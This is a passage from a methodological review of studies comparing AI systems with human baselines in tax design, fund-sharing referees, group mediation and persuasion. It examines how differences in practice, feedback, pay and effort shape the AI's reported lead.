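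The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. The workers learn how to raise their own scores under the current taxes, and the planner learns which tax rates raise the welfare of the whole group. Training is unstable because each side's learning changes the other's problem. If the planner tries very high rates early on, for instance, the workers can learn that working is pointless. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the workers for 50 million steps without taxes. In a second phase of a billion steps, they introduced taxes gradually and kept the planner's choices highly random at first, so that the workers learned to respond to many different schedules.

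The researchers used two measures of welfare. One is the average of the workers' scores, with more weight on poorer workers. The other is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is

1 − (N / (N − 1)) × Gini

where N is the number of workers and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. For example, if four workers end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, productivity is 100, equality is 0.67 and the product is 67. If a different tax leaves them with 15, 20, 25 and 30 coins, productivity falls to 90, but equality rises to 0.81 and the product to 73. The second tax is 10% better by this measure and 10% worse by total income.

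The AI planner had three opponents: no tax, a simplified version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and the Saez formula. In the preprint, its tax schedule beat the Saez formula by 16% on equality times productivity. In the 2022 article, it beat the formula by 12% on that measure and 8% on the weighted scores with four workers, and by 8.6% and 2% with ten workers in the same kind of world.

### Whether the Saez formula was a strong baseline

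The formula gives the tax rate on the next coin that a person earns at income z:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people earning more than z, relative to the average person. The term a depends on how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The last term, e, is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which incomes rise when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. If people respond strongly to taxes, e is high and the formula gives lower rates.

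Researchers can calculate G and a from incomes once they have chosen the welfare weights, but they have to estimate e. In the preprint, the researchers estimated it with a regression on 30,000 recent incomes and tax rates from the simulation. In the 2022 article, a similar regression gave an estimate of about 0.87. The researchers also ran the simulation with a range of other values and found that a value of about 3 gave the highest welfare. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the formula gives a tax rate of 31% when e is 0.87 and 12% when e is 3.

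For their 2022 comparison, the researchers gave the formula the best value of e for each simulated world and each measure of welfare. This favored the formula, since a government could not rerun its economy to find the best value. It also made the baseline stronger than the preprint's, and the headline lead is smaller in the later version. The choice of e may not explain all of the drop, because the two versions also differ in other ways, including the length of training.

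Even with the best e, the formula's assumptions did not hold in the simulation. The formula assumes a single period in which each person's response to taxes is independent of everyone else's. In the simulation, raising the rate on one of the top brackets led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the poorest workers, although they never earned enough to pay that rate. Workers also learned to pay less tax overall by bunching their income into some years. The formula leaves out both effects. Saez also derived it to maximize a weighted sum of people's welfare, rather than equality times productivity.

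The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers removed these complications. In a simpler economy, where 100 workers each made a single decision about how much to work, the AI planner and the formula produced almost the same taxes and statistically indistinguishable welfare. As with the two-item auction, the AI matched the theory where the theory applies, and its lead in the larger simulation comes from the complications that the formula leaves out.

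The simplified US tax often beat the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. In those cases, the AI's lead over the formula was larger than its lead over the best alternative in the study. In one of the ten-worker worlds, the AI's lead over the US tax was not statistically significant, even though the US tax was not designed for an economy of wood, stone and houses.

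The formula was therefore a good baseline for testing whether machine learning can improve on a leading theory in a more complicated economy, but it was a weak substitute for an economist. Tuning it meant adjusting a single number, while the AI planner, after a billion steps of training, could set seven rates separately every year. An economist with access to the simulation could have noticed the effect on trade or tried different rates. The study didn't test this, so how much of the 12% would remain against an economist is unknown.

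*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in ways the simulation allows. For example, the simulated workers could not hide income from the planner.

### Tests with people as taxpayers

The 2020 preprint of *The AI Economist* also reports experiments with people, but the participants acted as taxpayers under the same four kinds of tax system as in the simulation. None of them designed a tax system.

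The researchers recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, from a pool of about 300 people who had already practised the game. Participants played in groups of four for five minutes under each tax system, with the systems in random order. They earned $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score, which came to roughly $20 an hour.

Unlike the simulation, the game had no trading, because the researchers could not find a trading screen that people found usable. This removed one of the main effects that the Saez formula misses. They also replaced the adaptive AI planner with a fixed schedule called "Camelback", which had performed about as well as the Saez formula in simulations. They compared it with the Saez formula's average rates from the simulation, without refitting those rates to people's behaviour.

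The first batch of experiments had 58 participants and 51 usable runs. Camelback was comparable to the Saez schedule on equality times productivity. In the second batch, with 60 usable runs, Camelback did significantly better than all three opponents on the welfare measure that favours poorer workers. These results are encouraging for a schedule that came from a simulation, but they neither confirm nor refute the 16% lead, because the experiments did not include the planner that achieved it.

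The researchers also discarded 14 of the 125 runs because total income was below 1,000 coins, having seen signs of lost connections and inactive players. But taxes can also reduce total income, so this cut-off could have removed some of a tax schedule's worst results along with the technical failures.

### Newer policy studies

Later studies have changed the AI more than the opponent. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the workers and the planner. Up to 100 simulated workers, with biographies based on US census data, chose how many hours to work. The planner read the results of earlier years and adjusted seven tax rates. With long enough tax years, it reached about 90% of the estimated best possible welfare.

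The researchers compared the AI planner with the 2024 US federal rates and with a Saez schedule whose elasticity they estimated once, at the start. Karten and colleagues report that the planner achieved higher welfare than the Saez solutions, but also that its welfare was similar to that of optimal Saez schedules calculated from its own solutions. The AI seems to beat the formula when the formula is fitted once, early on, and roughly to tie with it when the fit is better. The better fit depended on the AI's work, so an economist working alone wouldn't have produced it, but it shows that poor fitting can account for much of the formula's apparent weakness.

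Choosing the best of several AI systems can also inflate AI's lead. Wang and Feinstein (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods with the Taylor rule, a formula that sets interest rates from inflation and the state of the economy. A simple method scored best, averaging −615 with a spread of 310 either way (scores closer to zero are better). With results this variable, the best of nine methods will tend to look good partly by luck, an advantage a single rule doesn't have. Comparing the winning method with the rule in a fresh run would reduce this problem.

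*EconGym* (2025), a set of simulated economies for testing AI policies, includes an opponent that is closer to real officials. It can replay policies that governments followed, in addition to using rules that people have written. But officials made those policies for a different economy and cannot respond to what happens in the simulated one. If the simulated economy enters a recession in a year when the real one grew, the replay still applies the policy from that year.

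### Comparisons with professional designers

Few studies have had an AI system and professional economists or officials design the same policy. The closest work from 2026 compares how well they analyse policies and economic data.

Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), a blog post, presents a study by Serafin Grundl in which AI systems and human economists estimated causal effects from the same data. Their median estimates were generally similar, though the human estimates included more extreme values. AI models then reviewed the work and ranked all three AI systems above the human researchers. The order was the same whichever model did the reviewing, so the result doesn't depend on one model favouring its own work. The ranking could still reflect preferences that AI reviewers share, so a ranking by economists would be a useful check.

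In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, AI agents write empirical papers on economic policy, and these papers compete in a tournament against papers by people. In *Following the Crowd*, Zampa (2026) uses the project to study whether the agents do better when they follow well-established lines of research. Good analysis helps a government choose a policy, but designing a policy also requires anticipating how people will respond to rules that don't exist yet.

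An older competition offers a better human baseline for policy design. In 2020 and 2021, the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge asked teams to build models that recommended COVID-19 measures for 235 places, balancing the number of cases against the cost of the measures. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024), 102 teams of experts from 23 countries submitted 169 models. XPRIZE competitions offer large cash prizes, and the teams could adapt their designs to the problem, which no fixed rule can do.

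The study's own AI method, RHEA, starts from the experts' models and evolves them further, so its results measure what AI can add to expert work, not whether AI alone can beat the experts. In the competition, many of the experts' models did much better than strong rules of thumb, so an AI system that had beaten only those rules might have ranked below many of the human teams.

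## Practice and feedback

A human designer can adapt to a new problem, as the XPRIZE teams did, but first needs a chance to try ideas and see how well they work. Practice means attempting a task before the test, and feedback means learning how each attempt scored. Someone who guesses the weights of a hundred parcels but never weighs one has had practice without feedback. Practice and feedback both differ from general experience, which is everything else a person has done that might help. Someone who has taught for twenty years but never written a multiple-choice exam has general experience but no practice at that task.

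Training can give an AI system an enormous amount of practice with feedback, while the people in a study may be doing the task for the first time. Coaching debaters before a persuasion study can narrow this gap. The gap can also continue after training, as when AI teams enter a series of forecasting tournaments and learn from their scores in each.

In a 2022 experiment by Koster and colleagues, players voted on how an AI and people each divided a common fund. The experiment shows the problem unusually clearly because the researchers reported how much practice each side had. Their AI was a small neural network trained for this one game, so the result is little evidence of what current general-purpose models can do.

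### The game and the vote

In this four-player game, one player receives ten coins every round. The other three all receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Below, (10, 4, 4, 4) means one player with ten coins and three with four.

Each group first played ten rounds in which everyone got an equal share of the fund. They then played ten rounds under one mechanism and ten under the other. The players knew these only as referees A and B and had to work out from their own payments how each one divided the money. Finally, each of the four players voted for a referee to run four more rounds. Each vote added 25 percentage points to the chosen referee's chance of running them, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less.

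The AI first competed against the strict egalitarian rule (equal shares), the libertarian rule and the liberal egalitarian rule, each of which corresponds to a position in political philosophy. The libertarian rule removes the incentive to live off others but preserves the richer player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule reflects the view that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting position, so it counts two coins from a player who has four the same as five from a player who has ten.

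To look for a stronger opponent, the researchers also built a family of rules that blend these three and ran simulated elections between them. The liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others, so it was a demanding baseline for a simple rule.

### How the AI learned to win votes

Koster and colleagues trained the AI on simulated voters because using live ones would have been too slow and expensive. They simulated the voters by training neural networks on records of 4,809 ten-round games from earlier participants. The networks learned to predict how many coins a person would contribute next, given what everyone had contributed and received so far.

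The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the fund had paid them relative to the coins they started each round with. The researchers therefore set the probability of voting for A rather than B at

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (a − b)))

where a and b are the player's total payments under A and B, each divided by the coins the player receives per round. Suppose A pays a player two coins more than B over the ten rounds. If the player has four coins a round, a − b is 0.5 and the chance of a vote for A is 67%. If the player has ten coins a round, a − b is 0.2 and the chance is only 57%.

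The AI was another neural network, with no memory of earlier rounds. In each round it took each player's coins and contribution as input and divided the whole fund into four shares. During training it refereed one set of simulated games while the liberal egalitarian rule refereed another, and the simulated players voted between the two. After each vote, the training program adjusted the network in the direction that would have won it more votes. After training, the researchers froze the network and tested it on new people.

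The quality of the AI's practice mattered as well as the quantity. The researchers trained a second AI in the same way, except that its simulated players cared only about maximising their own earnings. Under the voting formula, a coin given to a poorer player wins more votes than one given to a richer player. When players started with unequal amounts, the second AI favoured the poorer ones so heavily that the richer player's contributions collapsed. In a vote among 736 people, 57.2% preferred the first AI, which had practised on imitations of real players.

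The winning AI learned a variant of the liberal egalitarian rule. Like that rule, it rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

### Results against the rules and the referees

| Opponent | AI's share of votes, all starting amounts | AI's share at (10, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% | 70.3% |
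| Libertarian rule | 60.8% | 66.7% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained human referees | Not tested | 63.3% |

The first three rows show how much the AI's lead depended on the rule it was compared with. Against equal shares the AI won almost two votes in three, but against the liberal egalitarian rule its lead was modest and varied with the starting amounts. When everyone had ten coins, the AI took 64.5% of the votes. In the two most unequal settings combined it took 47.4%, which is not reliably different from half. With starting amounts of (10, 2, 2, 2), the liberal egalitarian rule beat the AI by 56.5% to 43.5%. The University of Exeter's press release, *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, described the AI's mechanism as "more popular with the players than any human-designed system". That is true of the overall totals but not of every starting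 condition.

For the last row, the researchers recruited 61 people who had already played the game to act as referees. The referees completed a tutorial and a 14-question quiz, then divided the fund in three ten-round practice games with simulated players. After each game they learned how many votes they had won. Before the real test, which took place the same day or the next, they retook the quiz, averaging 94.6%, and played a five-round refresher. The whole training took 30 to 60 minutes. In the test, they earned £2 for every vote.

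Each referee then ran one game for four new players, who also played a game under the AI and voted for the referee or the AI. The AI won 63.3% of the votes in the preprint and 62.4% in Koster and colleagues' published article. Some players dropped out, but this made little difference. In the 43 games that everyone finished, the AI won 62.2% of the votes.

The starting amounts for this test, (10, 4, 4, 4), were a fair choice. The researchers picked them partly because this was one of the two settings in which the AI had performed worst against the rules.

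### Five million games against three

The AI's training consisted of 10,000 updates, and it refereed 512 simulated games before each one, for a total of 5.12 million practice games. Each human referee had three practice games and a short refresher. The training divided the AI's games equally among eight sets of starting amounts, so the AI refereed 640,000 games that started with (10, 4, 4, 4). In DeepMind's summary of the study, Koster and colleagues wrote that the simulated population could generate "limitless data".

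The number of games overstates how much more practice the AI had, because the AI adjusted its approach only once per 512 games. It therefore had 10,000 chances to learn from feedback rather than five million. A person who thinks about each round may also learn far more from a single game than a neural network does. But 10,000 chances is still far more than the three that people had, and the AI also got much better feedback.

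Suppose a referee tries an approach that would win 40% of votes in the long run, and in the next game tries one that would win 50%. Each game has only four votes. If the players vote independently, the better approach gets more votes 48% of the time, ties 26% of the time and gets fewer 26% of the time. A referee would need about 50 games with each approach to see the difference reliably. Each update to the AI used feedback from 2,048 simulated votes, enough to show a ten-point difference clearly. The training program could also calculate how small changes in the payments would affect the expected vote, whereas the referees saw only the vote total.

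The preprint describes the referees' training as mirroring the AI's except for the number of games, but the practice opponents differed too. The AI trained against the liberal egalitarian rule, while the referees unknowingly competed against the finished AI for the votes of simulated voters. Practising against the opponent they would later face could have helped the referees, but it could also have discouraged them, since even a good approach would win few votes against a strong rival. The study can't show which effect was larger.

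### The old rule as the stronger human baseline

The table's comparison of two human baselines matters more than the headline result. With the same starting amounts, the AI took 63.3% of votes against the trained referees but only 51.8% against the liberal egalitarian rule, a statistical tie. People devised that rule too, so it is also a human baseline, and a stronger one.

There was no election between the old rule and the referees, but their results against the AI suggest how one might have gone. The referees won about 0.58 votes for every vote they lost to the AI, and the old rule won about 0.93. If these odds carry over from one opponent to another, the old rule would beat the referees with about 62% of the votes (0.93 to 0.58). The assumption is plausible here because the researchers' simulated elections produced no cycles in which one rule beats a second, the second beats a third and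 the third beats the first.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. The gap between 63.3% and 51.8% is 11.5 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 3 to 20 points if every vote is independent. Players in the same group had seen the same events, so their votes are not fully independent and the true interval is wider. The referees also did respectably compared with the libertarian and strict egalitarian rules. The AI's lead over the referees was slightly smaller than its lead over either rule, though the difference for the libertarian rule is well within the margin of error.

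A second reason not to treat the referee result as a test of human design is that the referees never had to write a rule. Koster and colleagues asked whether people could have devised a mechanism as popular as the AI's, but the referees only divided the money by hand each round. The AI always gave the same payments for the same contributions, while a referee with an excellent idea could still apply it unevenly, making it harder for players to see what earns a reward.

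On average, the referees gave the poorer players too little for generous contributions and rarely cut the richer player's payment to a low level. They may have had a poor strategy, or a good one that they applied inconsistently. The pattern could also come from averaging 61 people who each used a sharp cut-off at a different point, because the average would then change gradually. Having each referee write down a rule for a computer to apply would separate the quality of the strategy from the skill of carrying it out.

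### Three arguments that the referees were a strong baseline

The researchers acknowledge that the human referees received less training than the AI, but argue that the referees were still a strong baseline because they presumably had a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing and, unlike the AI, could remember earlier rounds. They also report matching the two sides' response times.

The first argument has some merit. People already know that others resent free riders and expect effort to be rewarded, while the network had to learn this from nothing. The referees had also played this game before, so they knew how it felt to receive an unfair payment. But everyday life rarely involves dividing a growing fund among four strangers for ten rounds and then counting their votes, and the AI's simulated players were based on data from thousands of people who had done exactly this. The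 referees' results also suggest that their general experience did not carry over fully. If it had, they should have done about as well as the liberal egalitarian rule, which is simple enough to explain in one sentence.

Memory should favour the human referees, who could, for instance, forgive one low contribution from a usually generous player. But it makes up for their lack of practice only if it helped them as much as practice would have, and in this game it may have helped little. The researchers withheld memory from the AI to keep its mechanism simple enough to describe, and players may find a referee who responds only to the current round easier to understand. Referees also need practice to learn to use memory well.

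The argument about response times is the most convincing of the three, but it doesn't address the difference in practice. Players might prefer a fast referee because it lets them finish sooner and earn more per hour, so the researchers made the AI wait for periods drawn from people's response times in a pilot study. In the test, the AI averaged 40 seconds per decision and the human referees averaged 33, so the AI won despite being slower. Slower referees did not get reliably more or fewer votes than faster ones. Speed therefore doesn't explain the AI's lead.

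### Learning curves and equal feedback

Giving both sides the same number of practice games would not solve the problem. At 33 seconds a round, a person would need more than 50 years without sleep to referee 5.12 million games. If the AI were limited to three games instead, a neural network that starts from random settings would have learned almost nothing. That test would show that people learn from fewer examples, but not who ends up with the better mechanism.

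A learning curve is more informative because it shows how people's scores change with the number of attempts and whether more practice would have helped. The invented figures below give two curves that both match the experiment's result after three games.

| Practice games | Referees' votes against the AI if they level off early | Referees' votes if they keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 37% |
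| 10 | 41% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 50% |
| 100 | 43% | 55% |

If the referees stop improving early, researchers can fairly say that the AI beats practised people. If they keep improving and are ahead of the AI after 100 games, it beats only beginners. The votes from the referees' three practice games could provide the first points on a learning curve, but with four votes per game, only the average over all 61 referees would be informative.

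Extending the curve to a hundred games would be affordable, because each referee would need only about nine hours and simulated players need no wages. At $18 an hour, the average that players earned in a follow-up experiment, 61 referees would cost about $10,000, roughly a quarter of that experiment's total cost. Researchers should measure the same people throughout, because if the weaker referees drop out after 20 games, the average rises even when nobody has improved. They should also measure the curve with good feedback, since people who see only four votes may stop improving simply because they can't tell which of their ideas work.

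Equal feedback is easier to arrange than equal practice. After each game, the researchers could have shown referees an expected share of the vote based on many simulated players, instead of a count of votes out of four. They could also have shown which player each vote came from. Both changes would bring the referees' information closer to what the AI's training program used, without giving them more time or attempts.

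More experience may not help the human side, however. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), groups played three games in a row under either an AI or a simple rule. The players' total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI and fell under the rule, so the AI's lead grew. The players were getting used to a mechanism rather than learning to design one, but the result shows why researchers should measure the effect of experience instead of guessing its direction.

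### Letting people use the simulator

Another remedy is to give human designers the simulated players and let them test as many ideas as they like. This works best if the designers write rules, because a computer can quickly run a written rule thousands of times. A person could then overcome much of the noise in the feedback without spending weeks running trials by hand.

The 2025 study comes close to trying this. Its game has a shared pool that holds at most 200 units. In each round a manager hands out units to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, and if players keep too much, the pool empties. The researchers trained an AI manager to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game. In the first experiment it produced about 150% more than the best of three simple rules, which shared the pool equally, in proportion to what each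 player had last returned, or by an even mix of the two.

The researchers then studied what the AI was doing. It was stricter when the pool was low and more equal when the pool was full, and it shut out players who gave nothing back but soon let them return. They turned the main idea into a rule of their own. The rule divides a fraction of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. With R units in the pool, the equal fraction is

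(R / 200)^k

They tried about a hundred values of k on simulated players and chose 22, which gave the highest total. With a full pool, this rule divides everything equally. It divides about 32% equally at 190 units and almost nothing at 150.

In the next experiment with people, the new rule and the AI did not differ reliably in the total they produced, but the new rule left players more equal. In a larger experiment, a retrained AI produced a higher total than the rule, but the rule still left players more equal, and players said they would rather play under the rule again. That preference is weaker evidence than it seems, because players were told how the rule worked but were told only the AI's goal.

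The AI beat simple rules by about 150%, but it only tied or slightly beat people who had studied the game with a simulator. Those people had also learned the central idea from the AI, so the study doesn't show what they would have found without it. A cleaner test would give one group of designers the simulator and another group both the simulator and the AI's solution. The difference between the groups would show how much the second group had learned from the AI.

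### Human baselines in the group's later work

The same researchers have not repeated the referee test with better-practised people in their later studies of this kind. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) returned to the original game with a new training method, in which the AI competes for votes against copies of itself. They tested the AI only against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest opponent from the earlier study. The AI won 54.3% of the votes, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p just under 0.06).

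Balaguer and colleagues provide a learning curve for the AI. They collected human data in seven stages and retrained the AI after each one. In simulation, each version won votes from the earlier ones until the gains stopped. Later versions also treated free riders more harshly. In one situation, a richer player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund from the fourth version and 6.1% from the seventh. The method needed 1,242 games of human data, about a quarter of what the original AI had used. Nobody has published a matching curve for human referees in this game, so it is unknown how well they would have done after the same number of games.

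*The Good Shepherd* (2022) likewise tested an AI mechanism on 236 groups of people and compared it with fixed rules. In their review of the field, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) repeat that the 2022 AI was more popular than people who acted as planners, but they don't mention that those people had practised for three games.

Related work on group discussion does use live human opponents. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in 2024, reads people's opinions on an issue and drafts a statement that the group might agree on. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, who took several minutes to do what the AI did in seconds. Writing such statements is closer to mediators' usual work than dividing coins is to anyone's job, so general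 experience should matter more here. To judge the AI's lead, a reader would still need to know how many such statements the mediators had written before and whether they had seen how participants rated them.

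## Pay, effort and people who use AI themselves

Practice and feedback help only people who are trying to do well. Many studies pay every participant the same amount for finishing, whatever the quality of the work. Someone who writes a sentence quickly then earns as much as someone who thinks about every word, and may earn more per hour. An AI system produces its usual answer without pay, so its lead over people on flat pay may partly reflect how little those people had to gain from trying harder.

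Some participants on flat pay work hard out of interest or pride, or because they fear that researchers will reject careless work, so flat pay doesn't prove that people made little effort. Readers need to know how much the researchers paid, what they paid for, and whether they measured effort.

### What a bonus can buy

A performance bonus that people first hear about minutes before a test can give them a reason to try, but it can't make them more skilled or attract more skilled participants. A large prize might keep someone who has never played the piano at the keyboard all evening, but they still wouldn't be able to play a sonata. Over several months, the same prize could pay for lessons, and it may also attract better players if researchers advertise it before they recruit.

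In the invented example below, an AI system shifts opinion by 8 points. The table shows how far human persuaders shift it and the AI's resulting lead.

| Persuaders (invented figures) | Flat pay | Performance bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 4 points, AI leads by 4 | 6 points, AI leads by 2 |
| Professionals | 6 points, AI leads by 2 | 9 points, AI trails by 1 |

The bonus halves the AI's lead over ordinary adults. If these adults are doing their best with the bonus, a bigger one won't remove the rest of the lead. Professionals can beat the AI, but not when they receive flat pay and make little effort.

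The form of the bonus also matters. Koster and colleagues paid their referees £2 for every vote, so every referee had a reason to try for more votes. A prize for the top scorers gives people who expect to finish in the middle less reason to try. Researchers can measure the effect of a bonus by offering it to a random half of their human participants and flat pay to the rest.

### Debaters on flat pay

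*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people in the United States were recruited for ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and political affiliation.

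When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64% of the time, leaving out ties (1.81 / 2.81). Without the facts, the odds were 22% higher, with an interval from 16% lower to 77% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) later withdrew the claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the facts than without them, because the corrected p-value is 0.07, just above the usual threshold for significance. The finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it had the facts still stands.

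Participants received US$3.15 for completing a debate, or about $11.80 an hour. The researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible, but the article mentions no payment for succeeding.

The evidence on effort is mixed. The researchers threw out 13 debates in which someone wrote nothing, nonsense or only a few words, or left answers incomplete, so the remaining human debaters did at least some work. They also wrote more than GPT-4, although the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. But people who debated another person tended to move further towards their own assigned side, away from their opponent's. That makes the human opponents a weak baseline, though not necessarily because of low effort, since the same thing happened against GPT-4 when it had no personal facts about its opponent. Arguing for a position may itself make people believe it more.

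The researchers suggest testing experienced debaters and campaigners next. Paying the existing debaters for each person they persuaded would be a cheaper first step and would show whether the flat fee had made them less persuasive.

### Persuaders competing for a bonus

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies often paid human persuaders nothing for success, or as little as $0.50 for each successful attempt. They set out to fix this problem in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*.

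Participants took a ten-question quiz with two answers to choose from for each question. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz included general knowledge questions, questions with one made-up option (such as "Shiamesh" as an alternative to the Incan civilisation), and forecasts of events two weeks away. Persuaders knew the answers to the first two types and saw recent trends for the forecasts. Each chat lasted two to three minutes.

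Every participant received £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive of roughly 350 human persuaders won another £10, and the most accurate quiz takers could win the same amount. A human persuader therefore had about a one-in-seven chance of winning the bonus, which works out to about £1.40 in expected pay.

The main result is the compliance rate, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer that the persuader was arguing for. A follow-up study used another model, DeepSeek v3, on a partly different set of questions. It had no human persuaders, so the researchers reused the results from the first study, but only for the two types of question that both studies included.

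| Persuader argued for | Claude | People | DeepSeek | People, shared question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 62.6% | 59.3% |

Claude led in every row, though its lead on right answers was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dropped the easiest questions. DeepSeek had a significant lead only when arguing for wrong answers. This may be because people who took the first quiz alone already got 70% right, so persuaders had less room to raise the score than to lower it. The comparison with DeepSeek is weaker because the two studies ran at different times and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them.

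Compliance rates make the human persuaders look more effective than they were, because many quiz takers would have chosen the same answer anyway. When the human persuaders argued for the right answers, quiz takers' accuracy was 7.8 points higher than that of people who took the quiz alone, and when Claude did, it was 12.2 points higher. When they argued for the wrong answers, accuracy was 7.8 points lower with the human persuaders and 15.1 points lower with Claude. By this measure, Claude was about twice as effective as the human persuaders at misleading quiz takers.

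### Whether the bonus produced effort

The researchers saved every chat, which gives some evidence about effort. Human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, and Claude wrote 70. The people sent about two messages per question, the minimum under the rules, so a typical message had about seven words. One person argued for New Zealand over an invented country with "new Zealand sounds better" and, when the quiz taker asked how confident they were, replied "very". Even a slow typist can type 14 words in a minute, so the time limit alone doesn't explain such short messages.

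Word count is an imperfect measure of effort, since a short message can be well chosen. Schoenegger and colleagues estimated how much of Claude's lead of about 8 points could be due to its longer messages, and their results are consistent with most of it or none of it. When they considered length alone, the estimate was 6.5 points, with an interval from just below 0 to 12. When they also allowed for tone and for confident or hesitant wording, it fell to 4.8 and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the lead was linked to Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely".

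If message length explains most of the AI's advantage, a better bonus might have closed much of the gap, since anyone can write more. Confident wording is also easy to learn. A follow-up could pay human persuaders for each success and show them an example of a strong message, which would raise effort and skill at little cost.

There is no sign that the human persuaders' effort faded during the quiz. They were about as persuasive on the last question as on the first. Claude's lead fell by about one point per question, from 13 points on the first to about 4 on the tenth, mainly because quiz takers grew more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. Its average lead of 7.6 points therefore depends partly on the length of the quiz, and a longer quiz would probably have produced a smaller lead.

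The study supports the claim in its title, that Claude was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive. But those people were ordinary participants with a modest chance of getting £10, so the result is little indication of how Claude would do against salespeople or trained debaters. In later persuasion research, experts competed for £1,000 prizes.

### Mediators chosen at random

Pay and skill are easier to separate in the main study of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compared it with human mediators in 75 groups of six people in the UK. Each group discussed four policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The researchers picked one person in each group at random as mediator. For each question, the others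 wrote their opinions, and the mediator and the AI each turned these into a statement. Group members then ranked the two statements and rated how strongly they endorsed each.

The researchers trained the mediators to write effective statements and paid them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Base pay was above the living wage, and bonuses could increase it by up to about half. Because the bonus rewarded every success, even mediators who doubted that they were among the best had a reason to try.

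The mediators seem to have made an effort. They spent several minutes on each statement and wrote an average of 105 words, compared with the AI's 126. The researchers had adjusted the instructions over several pilot tests to encourage longer statements.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, with no reliable difference in how fairly the two summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

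These results are good evidence that the AI wrote better statements than motivated beginners. But the AI also put in effort that a person could not easily match in a few minutes, even for more pay. For each statement, it wrote 16 drafts, predicted how every group member would rank them, and submitted the winner of this simulated election. It had learned to write and rank statements from the responses of 2,473 earlier participants. A human mediator with an hour and a few test readers could try something similar on a smaller scale.

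### What professional mediators might change

Professional mediators would need to win only six more of every hundred comparisons to match the AI, so greater skill could close the gap. They have more experience of describing a disagreement in words that both sides accept. But they may be no faster than anyone else at writing a paragraph from five short texts, and the test left out much of their usual work, such as asking questions and revising a proposal after hearing objections.

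In the study's other experiments, the AI could revise its first statement after group members criticised it. In three sets of groups, between 64% and 68% of people preferred the revised version. The comparison with human mediators had no revision stage. A test with professionals should let both sides revise, because a professional's experience would probably help most at that stage.

A forum post titled *Habermas Machine* stresses that the human mediators came from the same pool as the other participants. It also says they were untrained, but Tessler and colleagues did train them. The post adds, based on the study's supplementary material, that the human mediators increased agreement within groups about as much as the AI did. The AI's lead in the rankings may therefore matter little in practice if the aim is to bring people's views closer together.

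*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Because this objection is about the purpose of deliberation, a stronger human baseline would not settle it, even if the AI outperformed the best mediators in the world.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their mediators were not professionals. They write that the system is promising mainly for its speed, fairness and ability to serve many people, and less for any "superhuman" mediation. The later essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* repeats this point. This is a reasonable defence if a government wants to consult thousands of small groups and could never hire a professional for each. But the parties to a single high-stakes dispute could afford a professional, and the study doesn't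 show whether they should choose one over the AI.

### Research ideas before and after testing

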